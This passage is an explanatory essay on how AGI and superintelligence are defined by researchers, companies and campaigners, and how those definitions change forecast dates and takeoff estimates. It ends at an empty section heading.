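# How forecasters define superintelligence and artificial general intelligence, and what the difference does in timeline models

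## The two terms and the parts of a timeline forecast

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI about as capable as humans across most cognitive tasks, as opposed to physical ones. Artificial superintelligence (ASI), or superintelligence, is AI far better than the best humans or large human organisations at nearly all cognitive tasks. AI companies, academics and independent forecasters publish estimates of when AGI or ASI will arrive.

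Writers disagree about how far apart AGI and superintelligence are. Some put AGI at the level of a typical person, others at the level of an expert or of the best expert in each field. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025), in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, complain that the literature often uses AGI, superintelligence and "ultraintelligence" interchangeably. A date for either term therefore means little until the reader knows what its author meant by the term and what kind of number the date is.

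### Where the words come from

The idea of superintelligence came before the term artificial general intelligence. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the runaway result an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

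Good also estimated the difference in cost between the two levels, though he had no separate name for the lower one. A speaker on British television had said in 1962 that it was pointless to build a machine with a man's intelligence, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary intellect would not be worth the money, but he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone able to build one could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost. He did not explain how he arrived at the factor of two. If he was right, the two levels are barely separate milestones, because a project that reaches the lower one needs only to double its budget to reach the higher one.

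The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave "superintelligence" its standard definition in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). He defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. The intellect can run on anything and need not be conscious. Companies and the scientific community do not qualify, because they are not intellects and do many things worse than a single brain does. The scientific community, for example, cannot hold a real-time conversation. Good had guessed that the step from human-level AI to superintelligence would be short, but Bostrom treated its length as a separate question.

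Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines the term more loosely, as an intellect far above "the cognitive performance of humans" in nearly every domain that matters. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) repeats this wording. The looser definition replaces "the best human brains" with "humans", so a forecaster who took it literally could set a lower bar. Some later writers set a higher bar by comparing the machine with whole organisations.

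The name AGI is younger than the idea. Mark Gubrud used it in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security. He meant systems that rival the human brain and could replace human intelligence in nearly any industrial or military operation, according to *AGI*, a briefing from METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. The term spread from a book on broadly capable AI whose editors, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin, had not heard of Gubrud. Goertzel thought the working title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that he was not especially fond of the name but preferred it to "strong AI". That term seemed to insult the makers of existing systems by implying their work was weak, and philosophers already used it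 for a claim about whether machines have minds. Goertzel dates the exchange to about 2002 and the book to 2005. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, dates the exchange to 2001 and the book to 2007.

According to Todd's *Do we already have AGI?*, Goertzel wanted a contrast to narrow AI, such as a program that only plays chess. The book's definition fits that purpose. It requires some self-understanding and self-control, and the ability to solve varied problems in varied settings and learn to solve new ones. Unlike Gubrud's definition, it doesn't compare AI with humans. AGI is now commonly taken to mean AI that is "as good as a person", which raises the awkward question of which person.

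### Ability, deployment and effect

A definition can be based on what a system can do, what people have used it to do, or the resulting effects on the world.

Most definitions of AGI and superintelligence concern ability, so both terms fit on a single scale. Google DeepMind researchers drew up such a scale in 2023. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarises it as having a first level for today's uneven systems, followed by levels that range from matching the median skilled adult to outperforming every human.

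Ability and deployment can easily differ. Suppose an AI could do a radiologist's entire job, but the law required a human radiologist to sign every report. A forecaster would say the milestone had been reached if they defined it by ability, but not if they defined it by deployment. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), the DeepMind researchers chose ability for roughly this reason, since legal, ethical and safety constraints can keep a capable system out of use.

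Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, took the opposite approach in early 2026. She proposed the milestone of a self-sufficient AI population, meaning AI systems together with the chips, power supply, factories and robots they would need to keep copying themselves if every human died. An AI that could run the power stations might fail this test if its owners never gave it the robots. Cotra considers that an advantage. She expects AI companies and chip makers to automate their own work as soon as they can. Anyone who expects otherwise really disagrees with her about the future, and phrases like "cognitive tasks" tend to hide that disagreement.

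AI can also be defined by its effect on the world. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky (2016) defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. An AI that reads the scientific literature, generates hypotheses and designs experiments could qualify even if it failed at most of what people do all day. Karnofsky thought that AGI or superintelligence would probably be transformative as well.

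Since this leaves a great deal to judgment, he added a longer definition with three ways to qualify:

- AI able to do all the necessary work of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a change.
- AI able to do the tasks behind most of the full-time jobs of 2016, or over half of the world's wages, unaided and at a similar cost to human workers.
- Surveillance, weapons or some other technology that is itself AI and becomes the main driver of the change.

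The jobs test is a test of ability, so even transformative AI, a concept that starts from effects, relies on abilities when someone needs a way to check it. Karnofsky conceded that neither of his definitions strictly implies the other. Muehlhauser reports in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* that most people who come across the short version misunderstand it. An easy mistake is to call AI transformative because it is changing business or policing. Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone discuss such changes in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) and judge that they fall far short of an industrial revolution.

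Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think AGI fails as a milestone because the term mixes ability with effect. They argue in AI as Normal Technology's *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) that people care about AGI because of its expected effects, but a tester can only test the system. Their example is OpenAI's 2018 definition, systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work". Whether AI outperforms medical researchers depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on people, so in their view the definition describes the state of the world rather than a property of any machine. They also expect AI to take decades to spread through the economy, as electricity and computing did, and conclude that nobody could certify AGI in the sense that matters until well after the fact.

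Cotra, by contrast, doubts that regulation or habit would delay adoption inside the AI industry by more than a couple of years. Both views could be right, since the AI industry is a small part of the economy and unusually eager to adopt AI. The forecast date for any milestone that requires deployment therefore depends heavily on which part of the economy the forecaster means.

In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) sorts definitions of AGI by what each counts as the unit of achievement, such as task performance, economic substitution or efficiency at learning new skills, and concludes that these are different quantities, not several estimates of one. Averaging forecast dates for different kinds of AGI may therefore not give a meaningful date for any of them. The paper's detailed scoring of the definitions is one author's work, but the distinction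 between these quantities hardly depends on it.

### What a forecast consists of

A forecast needs a milestone, which its author should define precisely enough that people could later agree on whether it has happened. It also needs a probability distribution over dates, which forecasters call a timeline. Here is an invented timeline for AGI.

| Period | Chance that AGI arrives in it | Chance that it has arrived by the end |
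|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 5% | 5% |
| 2028 | 10% | 15% |
| 2029 | 20% | 35% |
| 2030 | 12% | 47% |
| 2031 | 8% | 55% |
| 2032–2040 | 25% | 80% |
| After 2040 | 12% | 92% |
| Never | 8% | |

The median is the date by which the forecaster gives the milestone a 50% chance of arriving, which in this table is in 2031. The mode, or most likely single year, is 2029. (The row for 2032 to 2040 has a higher total probability, but it covers nine years, so each gets under 3%.) Other percentiles are defined like the median. The forecaster gives the milestone a 10% chance of arriving by the 10th percentile, which falls in 2028, and a 90% chance by the 90th, which falls sometime after 2040. The distribution has no average date because it includes an 8% chance that the milestone never arrives.

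Timeline forecasts are usually skewed toward later dates, because AGI cannot arrive before today but there is no limit on how late it could arrive. The median therefore tends to come after the mode. Forecasts from different people are skewed the same way. When Müller and Bostrom asked experts for the year by which they saw a 50% chance of machines that can do most human professions, the median answer was 2040 and the average was 2081, even without the "never" answers.

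Newspapers have already confused the mode of a forecast with its median. *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario about AI taking over AI research, kept the year that its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, thought most likely, although his median had already moved to 2028. His co-author Scott Alexander suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that events would move at least that quickly about one time in five. When the team later published a new model, several newspapers compared the old mode with the new model's median and reported the difference as a delay. Part of that supposed delay was only the difference between a mode and a median, and AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) corrects the reports.

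Takeoff is the period between a first milestone near human level and superintelligence, and takeoff speed refers to its length. If AGI arrives in March 2030 and superintelligence in March 2032, takeoff lasts two years. Bostrom describes an extreme case in which a "seed AI" improves itself in ever quicker cycles and reaches superintelligence within weeks or hours, but he also allows for a more gradual takeoff. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt the fast version. They point out that AI already does part of AI research, but argue that data collection, the cost of computation and researchers' tendency to crowd around popular ideas could all slow progress. They add that they could be wrong.

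Adding the median takeoff time to the median date for AGI can give a date far from the median date for superintelligence. Suppose AGI is 1, 2 or 9 years away, each equally likely, and takeoff then lasts another 1, 2 or 9 years, also equally likely and independent of the wait for AGI. Each stage has a median of 2 years, so adding the medians gives 4. But the nine equally likely totals are 2, 3, 3, 4, 10, 10, 11, 11 and 18 years, and their median is 10. Five of the nine include at least one 9-year stage, which makes the total at least 10 years.

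Real models have too many uncertain parameters to list every combination, so forecasters use Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a value for each parameter from a range the forecasters chose, runs the model to get a date, and repeats this thousands of times. The share of runs that reach the milestone by 2035 is the model's probability for 2035. The AI Futures Project notes that the median of all the runs sometimes differs significantly from the result of a single run with every parameter at its median, as 10 and 4 did in the example. The spread of results comes from the chosen ranges, so more runs do not add evidence or account for factors the forecasters left out. The AI Futures Project therefore publishes "all-things-considered" forecasts, which include its members' own adjustments, beside the raw output.

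These models often use effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency. If a company trains a model with four times last year's computation, and its methods now need half as much computation for the same result, effective compute has grown eightfold.

An AI's time horizon measures its ability by the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, where length is the time a human needs. An AI that succeeds at half of the programming tasks that take a skilled person an hour has a 50% time horizon of one hour. At an 80% success rate, the same AI's horizon might be ten minutes. The introductory site AISafety.info describes a similar measure that Richard Ngo had proposed for AGI. A "1-second AGI" can do most tasks that take a person one second, and a "1-month AGI" can develop new apps and review scientific papers.

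The AI Futures Project's model links the two quantities. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), it uses measured time horizons on coding tasks to estimate how much effective compute an AI will need before it can replace a leading company's programmers. The forecast date then depends on when effective compute reaches that level. Extending the forecast from coding to AGI takes further assumptions, since programming is only one of the tasks in the definition.

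### The same beliefs, different dates

Suppose two forecasters, Ana and Ben, both expect AI to match human experts at nearly all cognitive work at the end of 2030, and to get far beyond the best humans four years later. A journalist asks each of them when advanced AI will arrive. Ana says 2030 because she has AGI in mind, and Ben says 2034 because he has superintelligence in mind. The journalist then reports that experts disagree by four years, although Ana and Ben differ only on which event the question was about.

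The confusion can also make forecasters who disagree appear to agree. If a third forecaster, Chloe, says 2030 and means superintelligence, she seems to agree with Ana, who doesn't expect superintelligence until 2034.

After naming the milestone, a modeller still has to choose where to set the first bar and how fast progress runs after it. Suppose Ana lowers her first bar from matching experts at nearly everything to automating a company's programmers, which she expects at the end of 2028. Her date for superintelligence stays the same, but her takeoff lengthens from four years to six, even though her beliefs haven't changed. The AI Futures Project describes takeoff as starting from "something like AGI or full coding automation", so two published takeoff lengths may start from different points.

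Forecasters estimate the pace of progress after AGI separately from the date of AGI, and the pace is probably harder to ground in evidence. The trends they extrapolate come mostly from years in which people did the bulk of AI research, but they assume that AI will do it after AGI. From the same AGI date, a modeller may get a takeoff of months if they think AI systems will greatly speed up research on their successors, or a decade or more if they think experiments and chips will still limit the pace.

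## Public statements that separate the two terms or merge them

Ana and Ben used AGI and superintelligence with their usual meanings, but company leaders and campaigners often write their own definitions. One person's definition of AGI can be harder to meet than another's definition of superintelligence.

### The wordings

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous" systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. An AI that needed constant supervision would not qualify, however skilled it was. OpenAI sets no minimum speed or maximum cost, and it doesn't specify which humans the AI has to outperform. In *Pathways to AGI*, Fletcher and Vu Khan (2026) find that Google's and Microsoft's wordings don't specify this either, so the comparison could be with the best person at a task, an average person or one picked at random. An AI that drafts contracts better than the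 average adult may still be worse at it than every practising lawyer.

Whether AI can do "most economically valuable work" is also hard to check. Fletcher and Vu Khan describe a more concrete test from Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, who prefers the term "transformative AI". An AI agent does a job without revealing that it is an AI, and passes if the employer hires it. For Mann, transformative AI arrives once AI can pass this test for half of all jobs, weighted by money. This is close to the jobs test in Karnofsky's longer definition.

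OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses looser wording, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which leaves out both work and autonomy. Neither version explains how AGI relates to superintelligence, and neither does the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) warns against a future in which a few companies control "superintelligence", hopes to put "truly general AI" in as many hands as possible, and then restates OpenAI's mission in terms of AGI. He doesn't make clear whether the three terms mean the same thing.

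Financial terms have also depended on the definition of AGI. Fletcher and Vu Khan discuss leaked documents in which OpenAI and Microsoft tied AGI to $100 billion in profits, under an agreement that Microsoft would not benefit from AGI itself. This test depends on sales as much as on ability, so OpenAI could postpone meeting it by cutting prices. Fletcher and Vu Khan suspect that the threshold creates an incentive for delay and vagueness.

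In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls his milestone "powerful AI". It has to be "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields", including biology, engineering and writing. It needs no body, but it can do anything a person can do remotely at a computer, more skilfully than the most capable humans, and can work alone on a task for weeks. The definition also includes millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In January 2026 he thought it could be as little as one or two years away, or considerably further.

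Campaigners have used the term superintelligence for what they want to prohibit. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and strong public support. According to the AI Safety Newsletter, more than 50,000 people signed, including five Nobel laureates. The call itself doesn't define superintelligence, but an accompanying paragraph describes AI that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". "All humans" could mean each person individually, so that the AI has to be much better at chemistry than the best chemist, or everyone working together, so that it has to outperform the whole profession.

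The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the same institute, uses both readings, one for each term. In Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* he defines "full" AGI as AI that performs essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts and can learn new skills. He concedes that no human has this kind of intelligence, and compares it to that of a large group of top experts. He defines superintelligence as AI that outperforms collective human expertise. METR sets both thresholds lower. It counts an AI as AGI once it can automate nearly all non-physical work to an expert's standard, even projects lasting months, and as superintelligence once it is better at intellectual tasks than every skilled human. An AI somewhat better than the top expert in every field would therefore be superintelligent by METR's definition but only AGI by Aguirre's.

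Amodei's powerful AI may be superintelligence by Aguirre's standard. Aguirre suggests, as a "bare baseline" for superintelligence, a large number of AGIs that are each much more capable than the top human expert, run at 100 times human speed and coordinate well. In a footnote, he likens this to Amodei's country of geniuses. If the comparison holds, Amodei's figure of one or two years was an early date for superintelligence, although many readers would take it as a date for AGI.

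Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, applies the word "superintelligence" to systems that may be narrow. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) starts with the common view that AGI matches human performance at all tasks and superintelligence goes far beyond it, but the "humanist superintelligence" he wants to build would tend to specialise in one domain and have limited autonomy. His example is a medical superintelligence, which he expects within a few years and describes as having "expert level performance" across diagnosis, along with strong planning and prediction in hospitals. He cites a Microsoft system that solved 85% of a medical journal's difficult diagnostic cases, against about 20% for doctors. A system that could only diagnose illness, however well, would not meet any of the other definitions here, of either AGI or superintelligence.

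| Milestone | Human yardstick | Breadth | Speed, cost and autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI, OpenAI | "Humans", unspecified | Most economically valuable work | High autonomy |
| AGI, METR | Experts | The vast majority of non-physical work | Must complete months-long projects |
| Powerful AI, Amodei | Nobel Prize winners and the most capable humans | Most relevant fields and all remote work | Weeks of autonomous work, 10–100 times human speed, millions of copies |
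| Full AGI, Keep the Future Human | Top experts, as if combined | Essentially all cognitive tasks | Autonomy; high speed and low cost expected but not required |
| Superintelligence, *Statement on Superintelligence* | All humans, by a significant margin | Essentially all cognitive tasks | No condition |
| Superintelligence, Keep the Future Human | Collective human expertise | All domains | Speed can count towards it |
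| Humanist superintelligence, Suleyman | Experts or better | Usually one domain | Autonomy deliberately limited |

### Two dates from Google DeepMind

Definitions of AGI can vary within one company. Google DeepMind has described AGI as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks (quoted by Fletcher and Vu Khan). In September 2026, two of its co-founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, launched a platform for essays on AGI with Google's James Manyika. Their launch essay requires all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain, not just human-level ability at most tasks, according to *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026). They wrote that current systems still failed at some basic tasks but that they expected those gaps to close soon.

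Hassabis has this stricter sense in mind when he gives dates. In *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, Kanchwala (2026) reported in October that Hassabis expected AGI in two to three years, which means late 2028 or 2029. Earlier in the year he had said three to five years, though other outlets give different figures. His standard is the full range of human cognitive abilities, and he has proposed an "Einstein Test" for it. Researchers would train a system only on what people knew by 1911, then see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

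The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of minimal AGI* summarises a December 2025 interview in which Legg split AGI into two levels. Minimal AGI can handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform, which is close to what he had called simply AGI in an earlier interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. Full AGI can do everything human minds can do, including developing new scientific theories and composing symphonies, and superintelligence goes beyond that. He gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years after it. Constantin reports that Legg told the Financial Times in September 2026 that it was too early to say AGI had arrived.

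Hassabis is more optimistic than Legg by at least a year when his forecast is compared with Legg's for full AGI, although a headline would make Legg seem slightly more optimistic. Full AGI is the right comparison because an AI that could come up with general relativity belongs in that category. In the December 2025 interview, Legg expected minimal AGI in roughly two years. Adding his three to six further years puts full AGI between late 2030 and late 2033, though he may have revised that date since then. The forecasts also differ in kind, because Hassabis gave a window without a probability and Legg gave a probability for a deadline.

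### Whether AGI would already be superintelligent

Some writers doubt that there is much of a gap between AGI and superintelligence, partly because an AI's owners can do things with software that nobody can do with a person. In a footnote to Keep the Future Human, Aguirre notes that an AI doesn't tire, runs faster on more computing power, and can be copied together with everything it has learned. In Amodei's definition, the computers that trained a model can afterwards run millions of instances of it. A company that trained one AI equal to the best human experts would therefore have a very large staff of them almost immediately, without any further invention.

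The other reason is that AI skills are uneven. Software has been far better than people at arithmetic and recalling facts for decades. If AGI has to match humans at everything, it arrives only when the AI's weakest skill catches up, and by then most of its other skills will be well past the human level. It would equal a top chemist at chemistry and a top lawyer at law, which no one person can do. Aguirre accepts this point and treats full AGI as a synonym for "super-human general-purpose AI".

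Aguirre keeps the two terms separate. To picture AGI, he suggests imagining the ten most capable people you know of combined into one tireless worker. Superintelligence could do things that no group of humans could, and dealing with it would be more like negotiating with a more advanced civilisation. Extra copies and speed multiply the work that experts could already do, but they may never produce an idea that none of those experts could have had. A hundred club players conferring on every move will still usually lose to the world chess champion. Amodei adds that the physical world may limit a fast AI. If a cell culture takes six weeks to grow, thinking 100 times faster does not shorten the wait. However, Aguirre blurs his own distinction between the terms by allowing an AI to count as superintelligent because of its speed.

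How close the two dates fall also depends on how many exceptions each definition allows. Here is an invented forecast for four skills.

| Skill | AI matches the best humans | AI far exceeds them |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 2026 | 2027 |
| Programming | 2026 | 2028 |
| Running long projects | 2028 | 2030 |
| Learning a new trade from a few weeks' practice | 2030 | 2034 |

If both terms require all four skills, AGI arrives in 2030 and superintelligence in 2034. If both allow one exception, the dates are 2028 and 2030. But if AGI requires every skill and superintelligence only "nearly all" of them, both arrive in 2030. A forecaster could erase the gap between the dates without noticing by combining Suleyman's definition of AGI, which covers "all tasks", with the Statement's definition of superintelligence, which covers "essentially all".

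The case for merging the terms is therefore strongest when AGI means matching the best humans at everything, and weaker for Legg's minimal AGI. Millions of fast copies of a typical person would be an enormous workforce, but they would not obviously include anyone able to do Einstein's work. Legg expects the step from minimal to full AGI alone to take years. In *What comes after AGI?* (2026), Genewein, Legg's colleague at Google DeepMind, likewise treats the progression from AGI to superintelligence as a continuum with several possible routes.

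There is also a practical reason to keep the two terms separate. The Statement's signatories want to prohibit superintelligence, and if AGI counted as superintelligence, the ban would cover OpenAI's stated mission. There is some evidence that wording affects policy advice. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American policy institute RAND, cites wargames from 2024 in which players recommended very different policies depending on how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had. Language models drafted the report and the researchers checked it. None of this shows whether the gap between AGI and superintelligence will be long, but if it is, governments will need a separate term for each.

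### Superhuman at mathematics and code, weak elsewhere

AI's abilities are uneven. In January 2026 Amodei reported that some of the strongest engineers he had met were handing almost all their coding to AI, and that models were beginning to solve open problems in mathematics. Eight months later, the DeepMind Institute's directors still saw AI fail at basic tasks. A hypothetical system with more uneven abilities could be better than every living mathematician and programmer but unable to remember last week's meeting or run a small shop for a month.

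A system that excelled only at mathematics and programming would not be AGI by OpenAI's charter, because those fields make up a small part of all valuable work. It would meet two of Amodei's three examples of what powerful AI can do, proving unsolved theorems and writing difficult software from scratch, but not the third, writing extremely good novels. It would also not meet his requirement of beating Nobel laureates in most fields. Aguirre puts such systems at an intermediate level, which he calls "expert-competitive" AI or partial AGI. When he wrote, he thought that OpenAI's o3 might already belong there in mathematics, programming and some hard sciences.

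Legg's minimal AGI sets the lowest human standard of all these definitions, but the system would fail that too. The standard applies to every skill, which can make it harder to meet than a higher standard that applies to most skills. Legg proposes testing a system on a broad set of typical human tasks, then giving teams of people full access to it for months to look for anything it can't do. They would quickly find the memory problem.

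Hendrycks and colleagues tried to measure this unevenness in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). According to Sarma and colleagues, the paper uses a well-educated adult as its standard and divides intelligence into ten domains, such as reasoning, memory and perception, based on a well-tested theory of human cognition. It adapts psychological tests for each domain. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with serious weaknesses in long-term memory. The scale stops at the level of an educated adult, so a system gets no extra credit for being better than every mathematician. An overall score can also hide a crippling weakness. If the ten domains count equally, an AI with full marks in nine and no long-term memory scores 90%.

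Under Suleyman's definition, by contrast, the system could count as a mathematical superintelligence, so superintelligence would arrive years before AGI. This is a problem for anyone who treats the two terms as points on one scale, however far apart. Sarma and colleagues also consider it possible that AI will stay exceptional in some areas and poor in others. In that case, an AGI that has to match humans at everything could remain decades away while AI transforms every industry that runs on software.

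The weak skills may not matter much for takeoff, though. A system this good at mathematics and code might do most AI research, and some forecasters use the automation of that research as their milestone, whether or not the system can do other tasks, such as running a shop. A system may also pose serious cybersecurity risks before it meets any definition of general intelligence, as Sarma and colleagues point out.

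### Ability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor, who reject AGI as a milestone, also object to ranking AI systems by intelligence. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes intelligence from power, the ability to change one's surroundings. People worry about superintelligence because of the power it might have, so Narayanan and Kapoor think a scale of intelligence measures the wrong thing. They argue that modern humans are biologically much like their ancient ancestors but far more powerful because they have better knowledge and tools, and that AI is another tool. On this view, AI should be compared with a team of people who also have AI, and testing it against an unaided expert exaggerates what it could achieve in the world.

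This objection applies to some definitions more than others. The Statement defines superintelligence only in terms of cognitive tasks. Amodei's definition of powerful AI includes internet access, the ability to direct laboratory equipment and millions of cooperating copies, so it already partly describes power.

One reply is that ability could turn into power much faster than it did with earlier technologies. Sarma and colleagues accept that electricity took two to four decades to raise productivity across American manufacturing, but software spreads almost instantly over the internet, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. A very capable AI might also help deploy itself. The ChatGPT figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because people can try a chatbot in a minute, but a hospital needs years to reorganise around one. The self-deployment argument is stronger, but it assumes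 an AI much more capable than ChatGPT was at launch.

Amodei answers a related doubt, that an AI without a body could not do much. He argues that it could take over existing robots or speed up the development of new ones, and that people already do a great deal on behalf of others they have never met. This shows that lacking a body is no great obstacle, but Narayanan and Kapoor's point is more about permission. Banks, regulators and employers can refuse to deal with an AI, and they would have their own AI to help them detect one.

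Some AI abilities can have effects without anyone's permission. For example, an AI that finds and exploits flaws in other people's software gains power over those systems directly, even if its maker never releases it. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend that safety and security measures respond to what AI can do, while labour and education policy can wait for measurable economic effects.

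## Google DeepMind's report on the path from AGI to superintelligence

Aguirre's definition of superintelligence compares AI with humanity's collective expertise. In June 2026, fourteen Google DeepMind researchers, including Legg, published *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which uses a similar but more specific standard. The report covers how AI could get from AGI to superintelligence and what might slow that progress. The revised version still gives no date for AGI, because the researchers want the analysis to hold whenever AGI arrives.

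### From an average person to a research field

Genewein and colleagues define an AGI as about as intelligent as a single human, meaning it performs at the median human level on most cognitive tasks. This is the "competent" level on DeepMind's 2023 scale. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) lists two levels between competent and superhuman. An "expert" system outperforms more than 90% of people, and a "virtuoso" system outperforms more than 99%. Since AI's skills are uneven, the first AGI will already be superhuman at many tasks.

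The report defines superintelligence as AI that outperforms large groups of human experts at virtually all tasks. AlphaGo, which plays Go better than anyone, doesn't count because it does nothing else. As a minimum, a superintelligence should reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. A group that size is roughly as large as a whole research field or a large corporation. The report fixes the technology at 2010 because the bar would otherwise keep rising as better tools made people more capable. With unlimited technology, the experts could even build a superintelligence and have it solve the problem.

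An organisation is harder to beat than the best individual. Suppose, for example, that designing a new airliner takes a company of 5,000 engineers five years, or 25,000 years of work. An AI slightly better than the best engineer in every speciality, but running as one copy at human speed, would outperform any individual and still need most of 25,000 years. To match the company, it would need thousands of copies that coordinate well, enormous speed, or much better ideas.

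Bostrom had observed that organisations do some things worse than a single person. Genewein and colleagues avoid this problem by counting the best result the group could achieve by any method, including leaving the job to its most talented member. Extra people help little in writing a sonnet, so for that task the AI has to beat the best poet. Their standard is therefore never lower than the best individual's performance, and for large projects it is much higher.

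Genewein and colleagues would place an AI that barely met METR's definition of superintelligence between AGI and superintelligence. A takeoff from their AGI to their superintelligence would include the whole step from minimal to full AGI, and Legg expects that step to take three to six years.

A standard this high is also hard to check. A literal test would require thousands of experts and ten years, which Genewein and colleagues concede is completely impractical. Nobody has a benchmark for general ability above the human level either, so a forecaster who used their definition might not be able to tell whether the forecast had come true.

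### A scale of intelligence and its upper end

Genewein and colleagues don't define the two levels more sharply because they think of intelligence as a continuum. They take this idea from two of their co-authors, Legg and Marcus Hutter. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) describes intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments and expresses this as a formula.

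An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that responds with observations and rewards. One of their examples is a game in which the player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins the best guess is always one. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player notices and changes the guess. The agent's overall score is:

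Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. The sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight. There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because they want the measure to reward agents that prefer simple explanations.

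Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 3, 5 and 10 bits and so weights of 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1,024. A specialist that earns the full reward in the 10-bit environment and nothing elsewhere scores about 0.001. A generalist that earns half the reward in each of the two simpler environments and nothing in the 10-bit one scores about 0.078, 80 times as much. For the same reason, Legg and Hutter conclude that IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would score lower than a very basic program that keeps statistics on which actions have paid off.

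AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter devised, achieves the highest possible score. It starts by treating every computable environment as a possible description of the world, giving more weight to simpler ones. It adjusts the weights as observations come in and picks the action with the highest expected long-term reward. A specialist may beat it at a particular task, but no agent does better on the weighted average across environments. Genewein and colleagues call this limit Universal AI and place it at the top of the continuum, above superintelligence.

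Nobody can build AIXI or calculate the exact score of a real system. Finding an environment's complexity requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of those programs run forever, and no general method can identify them in advance. A practical test can only sample a finite number of environments. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) proposes an approximation because the original measure is unsuitable for evaluating real agents.

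The theory is still useful for a practical definition. It defines precisely what it means for one general intelligence to exceed another, and it gives more weight to breadth, which a superhuman Go program lacks. It also sets upper limits, for instance on how efficiently any agent could learn from data.

However, it doesn't give a score for a human, an AGI or a superintelligence. Legg and Hutter did not know how a person would score. Because much of the brain is specialised for handling input from the human senses, they wondered whether people would do much better than some machine-learning algorithms. The weighting is also a problem. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) says that environments of 100 bits or less almost completely determine an agent's score, although nearly all environments are more complex. A hundred bits is about a dozen characters of text, and describing the design of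 an airliner almost certainly takes more than that, so the tasks that would distinguish a superintelligence from an AGI may barely affect the score.

The length of the shortest program also depends on the universal Turing machine, or idealised general-purpose computer, that runs it. Changing the machine alters each complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, which Legg and Hutter thought mattered little, but 20 extra bits divide an environment's weight by about a million. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that a bad choice of machine can make the ranking absurd. They constructed a machine that puts much of the weight on an environment where any departure from a chosen behaviour brings zero reward forever. If the chosen behaviour is to do nothing, an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum. With another machine, AIXI scores close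 to zero. Leike and Hutter considered such machines unnatural but knew of no successful way to pick out a natural one.

Genewein and colleagues say they don't use the score literally. They suggest one could limit it to tasks that interest humans now or will in the future, though a strict limit would invalidate many of AIXI's mathematical guarantees. So in practice, their definition of superintelligence depends on the comparison with organisations.

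### Four pathways and their obstacles

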